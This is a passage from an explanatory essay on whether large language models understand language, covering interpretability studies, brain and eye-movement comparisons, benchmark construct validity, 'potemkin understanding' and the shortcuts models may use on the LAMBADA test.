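Developers have since added much of what was missing. Many current models take images, operate software and read hundreds of thousands of words at once. Even with a long context, a model eventually loses what it has read unless the system also saves notes. The 2020 list is out of date, but the approach behind it still makes sense. Each of these parts can improve separately, so a model needn't start to understand at any one moment.

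### Command of language and its use in thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) makes a different distinction, between formal linguistic competence, the ability to get the form of language right, and functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to accomplish things in the world. Functional competence also requires logic, social reasoning and the ability to keep track of a situation.

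They base this on evidence that the human brain has a network of areas that responds to language but not to logical or social reasoning. *Large Language Models* (2023), which calls for more nuance in the debate, summarises their example of aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage. Some people with aphasia have trouble with grammar but can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what other people are thinking.

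If people can still think after losing much of their language, a machine might be able to use language without being able to think much. Mahowald and colleagues thought language models were roughly like this. Since the late 2010s, models had mastered much of the form of language, including patterns that seem to require abstraction. They were less consistent at functional tasks, and often needed something beyond next-word prediction to do them well. This helps explain why fluent text is so convincing, since the fluent speakers we are used to can think.

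The division resembles Bender and Koller's distinction between form and meaning, but it treats word meanings differently. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts them as part of formal competence, whereas Bender and Koller say that a model can't learn them from text alone. The paper also raises the possibility that models would reason better if the two kinds of competence were as separate in them as they are in the brain.

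*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate brain mechanisms don't show that language and thought develop separately. Language may also shape thinking in ways that tests of people with aphasia don't cover. The objection is reasonable because most adults who lose their language have already used it for decades to learn about the world. The aphasia evidence shows that a mature mind can do a lot without language, but it doesn't show that thought never depended on language.

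LAMBADA tests both formal and functional competence. In the "miscarriage" passage, formal competence tells the reader that the missing word is a singular noun, but the reader needs functional competence to see what the woman is hinting at. A model with only formal competence should do badly on such passages unless it uses a shortcut. GPT-3 and PaLM did well on LAMBADA with no training beyond word prediction, so if shortcuts don't explain their scores, they gained at least some functional competence from prediction alone. The later gains in mathematics came largely from further training, which fits Mahowald and colleagues' observation that functional tasks often need more than word prediction.

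### Three kinds of understanding inside a network

Researchers can also look for understanding inside the models themselves. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes, using the numbers inside it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, combine its results with the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how things connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects:

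- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions or appearances of the same thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things to facts about them, including facts that change.
- Principled understanding connects many separate facts through a rule that explains them all.

Their main example of conceptual understanding is the Golden Gate Bridge. A text may name the bridge, call it San Francisco's most famous landmark, or describe it in another language, and a model will predict better if it treats all of these as references to the same thing.

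A network processes text in layers. The activity of one layer is a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think models represent a concept as a direction in this space, so text about a bridge moves the point along a "bridge" direction. A model has far more concepts than a layer has units, so the directions overlap and no single unit stands for bridges. To separate the directions, Templeton and colleagues trained a second network in 2024 to describe the activity inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as a combination of a few directions out of millions.

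One of these directions seemed to represent the bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It responded most strongly to the bridge itself and more weakly to similar bridges or other sights in San Francisco. Claude usually replied that it had no physical form when asked about it. After the researchers forced the direction's activity to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

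The third test matters most because it shows that the model uses this direction to produce its answers. Without that test, the direction might have been a by-product that tended to occur with the bridge but did not affect the answers. The direction also responds to pictures, which bears on Bender and Koller's argument because it means the model's representation of the bridge connects to something other than text. But researchers still argue about how reliably this method finds the directions a model uses.

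Beckmann and Queloz illustrate state-of-the-world understanding with Othello-GPT, a small network that learned from lists of Othello moves without seeing a board. A player in Othello flips any opposing discs caught between two of their own, so a list of who played where doesn't directly give the colours on the board. Li and colleagues left a quarter of the game's possible sequences out of the training data. Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves in those sequences, so it can't have been relying on memorised games.

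Li and colleagues then trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's activity, to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Simple probes did badly, while more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. This left some doubt, because a complex probe might be computing the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Nanda and colleagues resolved much of this doubt in 2023 by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Simple probes could then read the board almost perfectly, because the network represented it from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Altering this representation changed the network's moves to match.

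The example of principled understanding comes from arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues trained a very small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so the count goes back to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network was trained on only some of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose sharply to nearly 100%.

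The researchers found that the network was treating numbers as positions on a circle. It turns by an angle for the first number, then by an angle for the second, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. Going past 113 just brings it round to the start again, so it never has to subtract anything. It then scores every possible answer c to the sum a + b:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

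The score is 1 when c is the right answer. The number k is how many times the positions go round the circle between 0 and 113, and one value of k isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from all the others. If k is 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one. If k is 20, that answer scores only 0.44, but an answer that is off by 17 scores 0.998, because 20 × 17 is 340, one more than three times 113. The answer that is off by 17 scores only 0.59 when k is 1. When the network adds up the scores for several values of k, only the right answer scores high for all of them. The actual network used five values.

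Nanda and colleagues also switched off different parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that the circular method had been developing while the network still seemed to be only memorising. Its accuracy on new sums jumped later, as a penalty on large parameters led training to remove the memorised answers.

Beckmann and Queloz call this principled understanding because a single method produces every fact in the addition table, including those the network never saw. It is probably the most convincing of the three examples, because we can follow the method and see why it always works. But the network only did addition, and there is no similar rule for understanding a story. The experiment shows that a network can learn a principle from examples, but not how often large language models do so.

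They also point out that a rule learned in training stays fixed afterwards, and that models found it hard to work out new rules while solving a problem. Their evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to another grid. Models have since become much better at these puzzles.

### Many mechanisms side by side

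Large language models seldom rely on a single method. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines one mechanism that estimates the sum at roughly 92 with others that work out its final digits, and gets 95. After the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway makes all sports more likely and another makes basketball in particular more likely. Even Othello-GPT combines its internal representation of the board with narrower rules, such as favouring edge squares late in the game.

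Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some reproduce memorised text, some apply crude rules of thumb, and some involve the kinds of understanding described above. They run at the same time with little overall control, and together they produce the answer. The better mechanisms don't always have the most influence. Near the end of a game, for example, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by then.

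Merullo and colleagues partly separated memory from more general skills in a model. They identified the parameters that matter for many different inputs and those that matter for only a few. When they removed the second group, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason and to answer questions about a text it was given. If a model kept most of its LAMBADA score after the same removal, this would suggest it was using the passage rather than remembering the novel.

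According to Beckmann and Queloz, people also use rules of thumb, but they can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe human understanding in much the same way. They compare it to the shift in astronomy from Ptolemy's complicated system of circles to Kepler's ellipses, and then to Newton's explanation of planetary motion by gravity. Understanding of this kind needs little data and makes clear what causes what.

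This contrast is probably too sharp, because it describes scientists better than it describes someone reading a novel. A reader who guesses "coffee" in the LAMBADA passage about breakfast is using loose knowledge about what people drink in the morning, not a principle. Beckmann and Queloz give an example in which a worse mechanism overrides a good one: models are less likely to accept a logically valid argument if it concludes that apples are institutions than if it concludes that apples are fruits. But people make this kind of mistake too, and Mitchell and Krakauer cite studies in which models had human-like biases in reasoning.

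Mitchell and Krakauer's main suggestion, which doesn't depend on the contrast, is that AI may already have produced new modes of understanding. They compare these modes to species suited to different environments. They also ask whether it is a mistake even to speak of understanding in language models, whether the models form compact theories as people do, and, if not, whether enormous numbers of statistical patterns could do the same job. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for the last possibility is "competence without comprehension".

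On their account, language models should do best on problems that need a lot of recorded knowledge, and people on problems with little knowledge to draw on but strong causes at work. That division has not held up well. Olympiad mathematics takes relatively few facts and long chains of reasoning, yet models were winning gold medals at it three years later. The more general idea, that there can be several kinds of understanding with different strengths, doesn't depend on people staying ahead in any particular area.

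### Comparing models with brains and eye movements

Two recent studies compared language models with what happens in people as they read. In *When word order matters* (2025; revised version published in *eLife* in May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned the brains of 30 people reading 108 sentences. The sentences came in six groups, each using much the same words. For example, one sentence has a cameraman bringing equipment to a director, and another changes who does what to whom by having the director bring the cameraman to the equipment.

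For every pair of sentences in a group, the researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were and how similar the sentences were in several computer representations. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, while a negative correlation means that sentence pairs with more similar computer representations tend to produce less similar brain activity. A separate group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

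| Representation of the sentence | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its words, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Diagram of how its parts relate | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Words grouped by their role in the event | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers matched the brain better than a method that ignored word order, but worse than the two methods that explicitly represented the sentence's structure. The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) also tested how four language models represent who did what to whom, and found that these representations differed from people's judgements of similarity.

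Models may still be able to tell who brought whom. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than any method in the table. The method that best matched the brain also used GPT-4 to work out the role of each word. The researchers stress that transformers can represent these roles, but claim that transformers don't combine words and roles into a representation of the whole sentence in the way the brain does.

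Even this claim needs caution, because all the correlations with brain activity are very small. The correlation for people's own ratings was close to zero, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that this was partly because the raters compared sentences directly, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. If a model can fail to match the brain scans for the same reasons that people's ratings do, a poor match is weak evidence of how well the model grasps meaning.

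In the other study, *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading sentences that are easy to misread, such as "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial." Most readers first assume that the suspect sent the file, then learn from the word "deserves" that someone sent it to the suspect. The control version prevents the misreading by adding "who was" before "sent".

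The researchers wanted to know whether these sentences are hard simply because the revealing word is unexpected. They measured this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of three bits. They took 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models and used ordinary sentences from news and fiction to work out how much each bit usually slows readers down. They then used that rate to predict the extra difficulty in the misleading sentences. The table gives the results for the revealing word.

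| Effect of the misleading structure | Readers | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reading time, when the eyes then move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers look back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time including rereading, when they look back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the slowdown quite well when people kept reading, but it badly underpredicted rereading. At the following word, the extra time including rereading was 584 milliseconds, 20 times the largest prediction. Models that predicted text better did worse on this, because they assigned lower surprisal to the misleading sentences. The researchers estimated that even the low end of their range for the following word would require the revealing word's surprisal to be about 34 bits higher than in the control sentence, making the word 17 billion times less probable. No word in the experimental sentences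 had a surprisal above 25 bits.

Timkey and colleagues conclude that predictability can explain how people recognise words and keep reading, but that rereading reflects another process, in which readers find and repair a mistake. This is good evidence that human comprehension involves more than predicting the next word, but weaker evidence about what language models lack. Surprisal measures how improbable the model rated a word, not how it processed the word afterwards. A standard transformer also passes every token through the same number of layers, so it might correct its interpretation without any sign of extra processing.

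The National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* presents the study as showing that today's language models process language like people "only partly". That is a fair description of the models tested, but they were mostly small and old, including GPT-2 and others with at most 12 billion parameters. The study also didn't test models that write out intermediate steps, which can reconsider an earlier part of a sentence.

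### Whether a different process counts against understanding

One view is that getting the right answers by a very different process from ours counts against a model's understanding, because the process determines how the model will handle new cases. For example, the network that learned modular addition got all its training sums right while it was memorising them, and still did after it had learned the circular method. Those sums couldn't have revealed the change, but on new sums the network went from mostly wrong to almost always right. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar point about trust. If a person explains something well, we can usually expect them to handle related cases. We have less reason to expect this of a model, because its answer may have come from a shallow rule that happened to work.

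The same network also supports the opposite view, that using a different process makes a model less like people but doesn't show that it lacks understanding. The network adds by rotating several circles and comparing cosines, which nobody does in their head, but the method works for every sum because it relies on real mathematical relationships. If this doesn't count as a grasp of modular addition just because people do it differently, then understanding has been defined as something only people can have. Mitchell and Krakauer's "new modes" allow for understanding of this kind, and Beckmann and Queloz say explicitly that understanding can be real even if it is strange.

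These views are compatible if the differences that matter are those that affect how well a system handles new cases. By that standard, the brain scans and eye movements are evidence that models are unlike people, but they are very little evidence about whether models understand. Neither study found models misinterpreting the sentences, and GPT-4's ratings were close to people's. The mixture of mechanisms is a more serious concern, because a model can have a good mechanism and still use a bad one to answer. Researchers can use controlled questions to measure how often that happens in current models.

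## The case that benchmarks of this kind cannot decide the matter

A model can give a right answer for a good reason or a bad one, and its score is the same either way. Psychologists have a similar problem with people. They can't directly measure qualities such as intelligence or openness to experience, which they call constructs, so they infer them from answers to questions. Those answers may also depend on other things, such as how well someone reads. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955.

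Several kinds of evidence can support the validity of a comprehension test. Its questions should cover all the important parts of comprehension. People's scores should correlate with their scores on other comprehension tests (convergent validity) and less strongly with their scores on tests of other abilities, such as arithmetic (discriminant validity). Cloze tests showed weak discriminant validity among second-language learners, whose scores also correlated with their scores on tests of dictation, grammar and vocabulary.

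Critics of these benchmarks argue that a score can't show whether a model understands language until someone has shown what the test measures. They can argue this without believing that models lack understanding.

### What a LAMBADA score of 90% supports

A score of 90% could support several claims about a model, and each broader claim needs a further assumption.

| Claim about the model | What else has to be true |
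|---|---|
| It can predict the last words of passages like these | The test passages are a fair sample, and the model did not see them in training |
| It uses the whole passage to do so | The model cannot find the word from the last sentence alone, just as people could not |
| It understands stories | Finding the word takes understanding, and the passages cover most of what understanding a story involves |
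| It understands language | What is true of short passages of English popular fiction is true of other texts and other uses of language |

A high LAMBADA score doesn't even show that a network predicts words well in general. LAMBADA's passages are the few that passed a strict selection, so success on them doesn't necessarily carry over to ordinary passages. The 2017 network that could answer only with words from the passage did far worse on the control set of ordinary passages than on LAMBADA.

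The evidence that predicting LAMBADA's missing word requires the whole passage comes from tests on people, and a model trained on trillions of words may be better than people at guessing the word from one sentence. Testers can check this by deleting the context, as Kaushik and Lipton did with the Children's Book Test. If the model's score fell sharply, it must have been using something in the deleted text, although that might be only the names that appear there.

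It is more doubtful whether the passages cover story understanding. Most answers are names or other nouns, so a model could lose track of the order of events and still do well. LAMBADA also doesn't test other parts of understanding language, such as following instructions, noticing that someone is being evasive, and asking what a person meant. A model that improved from 90% to 100% would be better at predicting such words, but its improvement would not provide more support for the other assumptions.

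### Tests presented as general

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to tests that their makers or users treat as measures of a general ability. The title comes from a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

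Raji and colleagues' main example from language is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of nine tasks. Its creators started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing problems or complicated formats. According to Raji and colleagues, the benchmark shows whether a model can do those particular tasks, but it doesn't cover the skills of understanding systematically. For instance, it neglects negation and what speakers imply. They don't think adding more tasks would help.

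The label matters because people repeat it. In January 2021, after its model scored higher than humans on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

This criticism applies less to LAMBADA, which is a single task whose creators selected the passages by explicit rules. But their statement that word prediction can probe "almost any aspect of text understanding" encourages the same mistake. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for specific, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they recommend studying a system's errors, or changing one detail of the input to see how the output changes. Those methods are also tests, so Raji and colleagues are objecting to what people conclude from a single score.

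### What a sound test would need

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, are more sympathetic to the goal of measuring language understanding. They argue that a benchmark should validly test the relevant skills, have reliable answers, include enough items to detect real differences between models, and not reward harmful social biases. In their view, no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria.

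A valid test should have few enough accidental clues that a model can't get a near-human score without the language skills being tested. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple way to check whether a test meets this standard.

They cite LAMBADA as an example of adversarial filtering, which means building a test from items that existing models get wrong. This removes easy items, but it also removes items that test skills those models have already mastered, so the test may no longer cover everything the task requires. Filtering can also reward a model for being different instead of better. Suppose two models each miss 20% of a large set of questions, but not the same 20%. On a test made only of the questions the first model missed, that model scores 0% and the second could score about 80%, though neither is better overall.

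This explains the zeros in 2016 well, but it can't explain much of the 90% that later models scored. The 2016 models got only about a fifth of *ordinary* passages right, so a model that merely differed from them would still have failed most of the time.

Bowman and Dahl's point about the number of items affects LAMBADA more now than it did then. They estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same proportion of the remaining errors but takes about a hundred times as many items to detect. By that estimate, LAMBADA's 5,153 test passages are too few to detect the second improvement.

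For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

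Applying their advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but think its creators should have explained how the problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly. LAMBADA similarly needs an explanation of how its test on stories relates to language more broadly. Bean and colleagues also suggest stating what a contested term excludes, such as repeating a memorised answer. Paperno and colleagues partly did this when they reported how poorly a few crude guessing rules scored.

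### Potemkin understanding

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but teachers still learn a lot from the results. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. If a model misunderstands haikus in a way no person does, an exam written for people may contain no question that reveals it.

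They state this formally. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each of them 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and f\* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S for which:

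if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

So a person who gets every keystone question right must understand the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it also gets them all right but its interpretation is not f\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

For example, suppose the only mistake people ever make about haikus is to think that the syllable pattern is 5-8-5. Asking a person whether a 5-7-5 poem about a frog is a haiku would then be enough to test whether they know what a haiku is. A model that accepts any three-line poem about nature would also pass this test, but it would wrongly accept a 4-9-2 poem about the moon.

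Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones, sets of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand a concept, are valid tests for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Strictly, it is enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack. LAMBADA depends on a similar assumption, because its last human check ruled out only ways that *people* might find the word without the story.

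Tests made for people are sometimes invalid when given to models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers didn't group into the five traits found in people's answers. But this is a problem with describing one's own personality, and comprehension tests may work better.

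### The experiment and the replies to it

Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, then to use them by deciding whether something was an example, producing an example under given constraints, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When the definition was right, they still got about 28% of the yes-or-no decisions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% when editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, wrote lines that didn't, and then recognised that they didn't.

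*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding even in people. It also objects that nobody gave people the same tasks. This matters because a potemkin is by definition a combination of answers that no person would give. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but examples can't show how often people would fail the tasks.

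The post's author also objects that the paper makes its error rates look worse by doubling them. This is true of the rate for yes-or-no decisions, which is reported as 0.55 on a scale where guessing would score 1. The author halves the other two rates as well, but according to the paper only the first was doubled, so the 40% figures need no correction. Even with the lower numbers, the author accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time.

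Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the complaint about definitions. They also tried requiring a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with passing the keystone, and later performance was only modestly better. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time, so a failure could reflect either misunderstanding or an occasional slip.

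The researchers also had models check their own work. Each model produced either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. Models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a separate procedure, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. About 31% of the grades differed from what a consistent model would have given.

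The paper calls this second result a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model might also approve its own wrong answers. That seems too strong. In the paper's example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then failed to agree with its own answer, but a person who understands cousins could easily miscount the generations once. The two procedures also rank the models quite differently. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most often about their examples, yet had two of the three lowest rates in the grading procedure. If both procedures measured incoherent understanding, their results should agree better. Critics find the same lack of convergent validity in benchmarks.

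All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the argument behind the experiment doesn't depend on the rates. Anyone who infers understanding from a test made for people has to assume that models misunderstand only in the ways people do.

### Whether many imperfect tests add up

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that nobody has to rely on one test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, illustrates the argument with mathematics benchmarks. Any one of them might be contaminated or contain wrong answers, but there are many, and their separate errors should tend to cancel out.

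Averaging the results of many tests reduces independent errors. If 25 tests each have a random error of five points, their average has an error of about one point. But if all 25 share a flaw that adds five points to every score, the average is still five points too high. So agreement between tests is convincing only if they don't share weaknesses.

Kearns tried to measure construct validity from the pattern of agreement, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The puzzles include detecting sarcasm, interpreting dates and tracking objects as people swap them. The method builds on a standard model from psychology:

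x = Lf + e

Here x is a list of one system's scores on the 19 sets, f is a shorter list of its underlying capabilities, L gives how strongly each set depends on each capability, and e is the error particular to each set. Nobody observes f directly, so a statistical program finds the values of L and f that best reproduce the scores.

When Kearns fitted this model with five capabilities, one accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets shared, and it rose with the number of parameters in the system. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar dominant factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that the factor is mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns therefore made each capability depend explicitly on size, and also let scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases. The shared variation then divided more evenly, with the three largest capabilities accounting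 for 41%, 36% and 14%. These seemed to correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and common sense, and to keeping track of things over several steps.

The evidence that this is an improvement is mixed. Adding size improved the results on two measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, but slightly worsened the overall fit to the scores. Kearns also used the capabilities to predict how the best 20% of models would do on a puzzle set left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for the leading alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the advantage came from a single puzzle set, in which the model is given a list of what someone did during a day and must work out when they could have fitted in another activity.

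It is also unclear what population the 4,395 models represent, since many systems on public leaderboards are slight variations of one another. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier snapshot of the same leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones, while Kearns kept every model with complete results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) avoids this kind of analysis because it is unclear how to assemble a proper sample of models. Kearns's work is a promising way to test claims about capabilities, but it doesn't yet show that any benchmark measures understanding.

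In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension agreed with each other, but benchmarks for different abilities often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

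One benchmark in the study, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ's rankings of models resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests.

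Desai and colleagues point out that they didn't separate out general ability, which may raise scores on everything. A defender of benchmarks could welcome that explanation, since a model that understood language should be good at many different tasks, but the same pattern would appear if larger models were simply better at everything, including using shortcuts. Agreement between existing tests is therefore good evidence that some models are more capable than others, but much weaker evidence that the shared ability is comprehension.

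Defenders also reply that critics may be asking for something no test could provide. Bowman and Dahl concede that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures an abstract skill. But they argue that concrete benchmarks are all anyone has for evaluating models, so researchers should make the connection between benchmark and skill as strong as they can. Similarly, teachers learn from exams even though they can't prove that an exam measures understanding.

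This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject every possible result. But it doesn't justify a broad conclusion from LAMBADA alone, because critics have named specific checks that could support or undermine that conclusion, such as removing the context or changing a detail of the story. Critics also have to accept good results from the tests they use. If GPT-4o's failure to write an ABAB poem counts against its grasp of rhyme, then a later model's ability to write such poems reliably, on unfamiliar subjects and with unusual rhymes, is evidence that it does grasp rhyme.

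## Whether the right word can be found by shortcuts or from memory

A model could get 90% of LAMBADA right without following the stories if it had good enough rules for choosing a likely word, or if it had been trained on the novels. Researchers have looked for both, and their results allow a rough estimate of how much of a model's score each could explain.

### Readers that could only pick a word from the passage

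The best evidence on simple rules comes from the networks that raised the LAMBADA record from 7.3% to 49.0% in 2017. These networks, which Chu and colleagues called readers, had learned nothing from other text beforehand and could answer only with a word already in the passage.

They trained on most of the 1,827,123 passages that a program had collected from the Book Corpus. The program kept a passage if its last word also appeared in the context, the context had four or five sentences and at least 50 words, and the target sentence had more than ten words. The set could be so large because nobody checked whether a person could guess the answers.

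A reader goes through the context in both directions and represents each position as a list of numbers. It represents the target sentence, with its blank, as another list, compares that list with each position's list, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The better readers add up the weights for each word and answer with the word that has the highest total, as the network of Hoang and colleagues did a year later. This design favours words that the passage repeats.

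Repetition is a useful clue in LAMBADA. Chu and colleagues tested rules that ignore meaning and pick one word from the context, leaving out very common words such as "the".

| Method | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|
| First word in the context | 3.8% |
| Random word from the context | 5.6% |
| Last word in the context | 6.2% |
| Most frequent word in the context | 11.7% |
| Attention Sum Reader | 41.4% |
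| Attention Sum Reader with surface clues | 44.5% |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 45.4% |
| Gated-Attention Reader with surface clues | 49.0% |

Picking the most frequent word beat every system of 2016, but the best reader got four times as many passages right as that method did, so it had learned to do much more than count words. Since it had no way to give the right answer for 17% of the passages, it solved about 59% of those it could have solved. In another 24% of all passages, the right word was its second or third choice.

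The surface clues were how often a word occurs in the context, how early it first occurs, whether it also appears in the target sentence, and whether the word before it matches the word before the blank. None of these depends on what happens in the story, but together they added three to four points to each reader's score.

### What a hundred passages required

Chu and colleagues examined 100 random passages from the development set to find out what the readers were good at. One native English speaker first guessed the missing words and got 86 right. These included 79 of the 87 words that were in the context, but only seven of the other 13.

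The researchers then labelled each passage with the least understanding they thought it required. Some passages got more than one label, so the numbers in the table add up to 127.

| What the passage requires | Passages | Best reader | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing that the blank needs a name, when the context has only one | 9 | 89% | 100% |
| Keeping track of who is speaking | 19 | 84% | 100% |
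| Recognising a simple reference to something mentioned | 18 | 56% | 72% |
| Making one inference from how the text develops | 16 | 50% | 88% |
| Connecting events or turns of a conversation more loosely | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Working out what pronouns and similar words refer to | 21 | 38% | 90% |
| Using outside knowledge | 24 | 21% | 88% |
| All passages | 100 | 55% | 86% |

An example of a single inference is that if someone leaves one thing and goes to look for another, the two must be different. A looser connection is that if a customer asks where something is, the supplier may answer that they have plenty of it. The outside knowledge in one passage was that explosions make a noise.

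The two easiest labels cover at most 28 passages, and the reader got about 24 of those right. So about a quarter of LAMBADA can be answered from cues that require almost no understanding. It seems reasonable to count simple references as shallow too, because Chu and colleagues say that matching words to the context is enough for these. That raises the share to at most 46%.

The reader got 55 passages right, so at least 21 of those had none of these three labels. It may have followed the story in some of them. But guessing also works quite well once the choice is down to two names, and the reader's accuracy was 50% or lower for each of the harder kinds of passage. The 21% for outside knowledge probably understates what the reader had learned, because some of those answers, like "coffee", may not have been in the context.

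These figures are rough because each row has only nine to 24 passages, so a single passage changes the result by four to 11 points. The labels also reflect what the researchers thought a person would need to find the word, and a network may find it another way. "Noise" is a likely word after an explosion in any novel, so a model could fill it in from word associations that a 2017 reader hadn't learned. LAMBADA may therefore have more shortcuts for a large language model than the table suggests.

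### Word overlap in tests of inference

Another test shows how far a model can get with a shortcut before anyone notices. In an inference test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models did well on such tests by using three simple rules:

- The second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".
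- The second sentence follows if it is an unbroken stretch of the first. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced".
- The second sentence follows if it is a complete grammatical unit within the first. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept".

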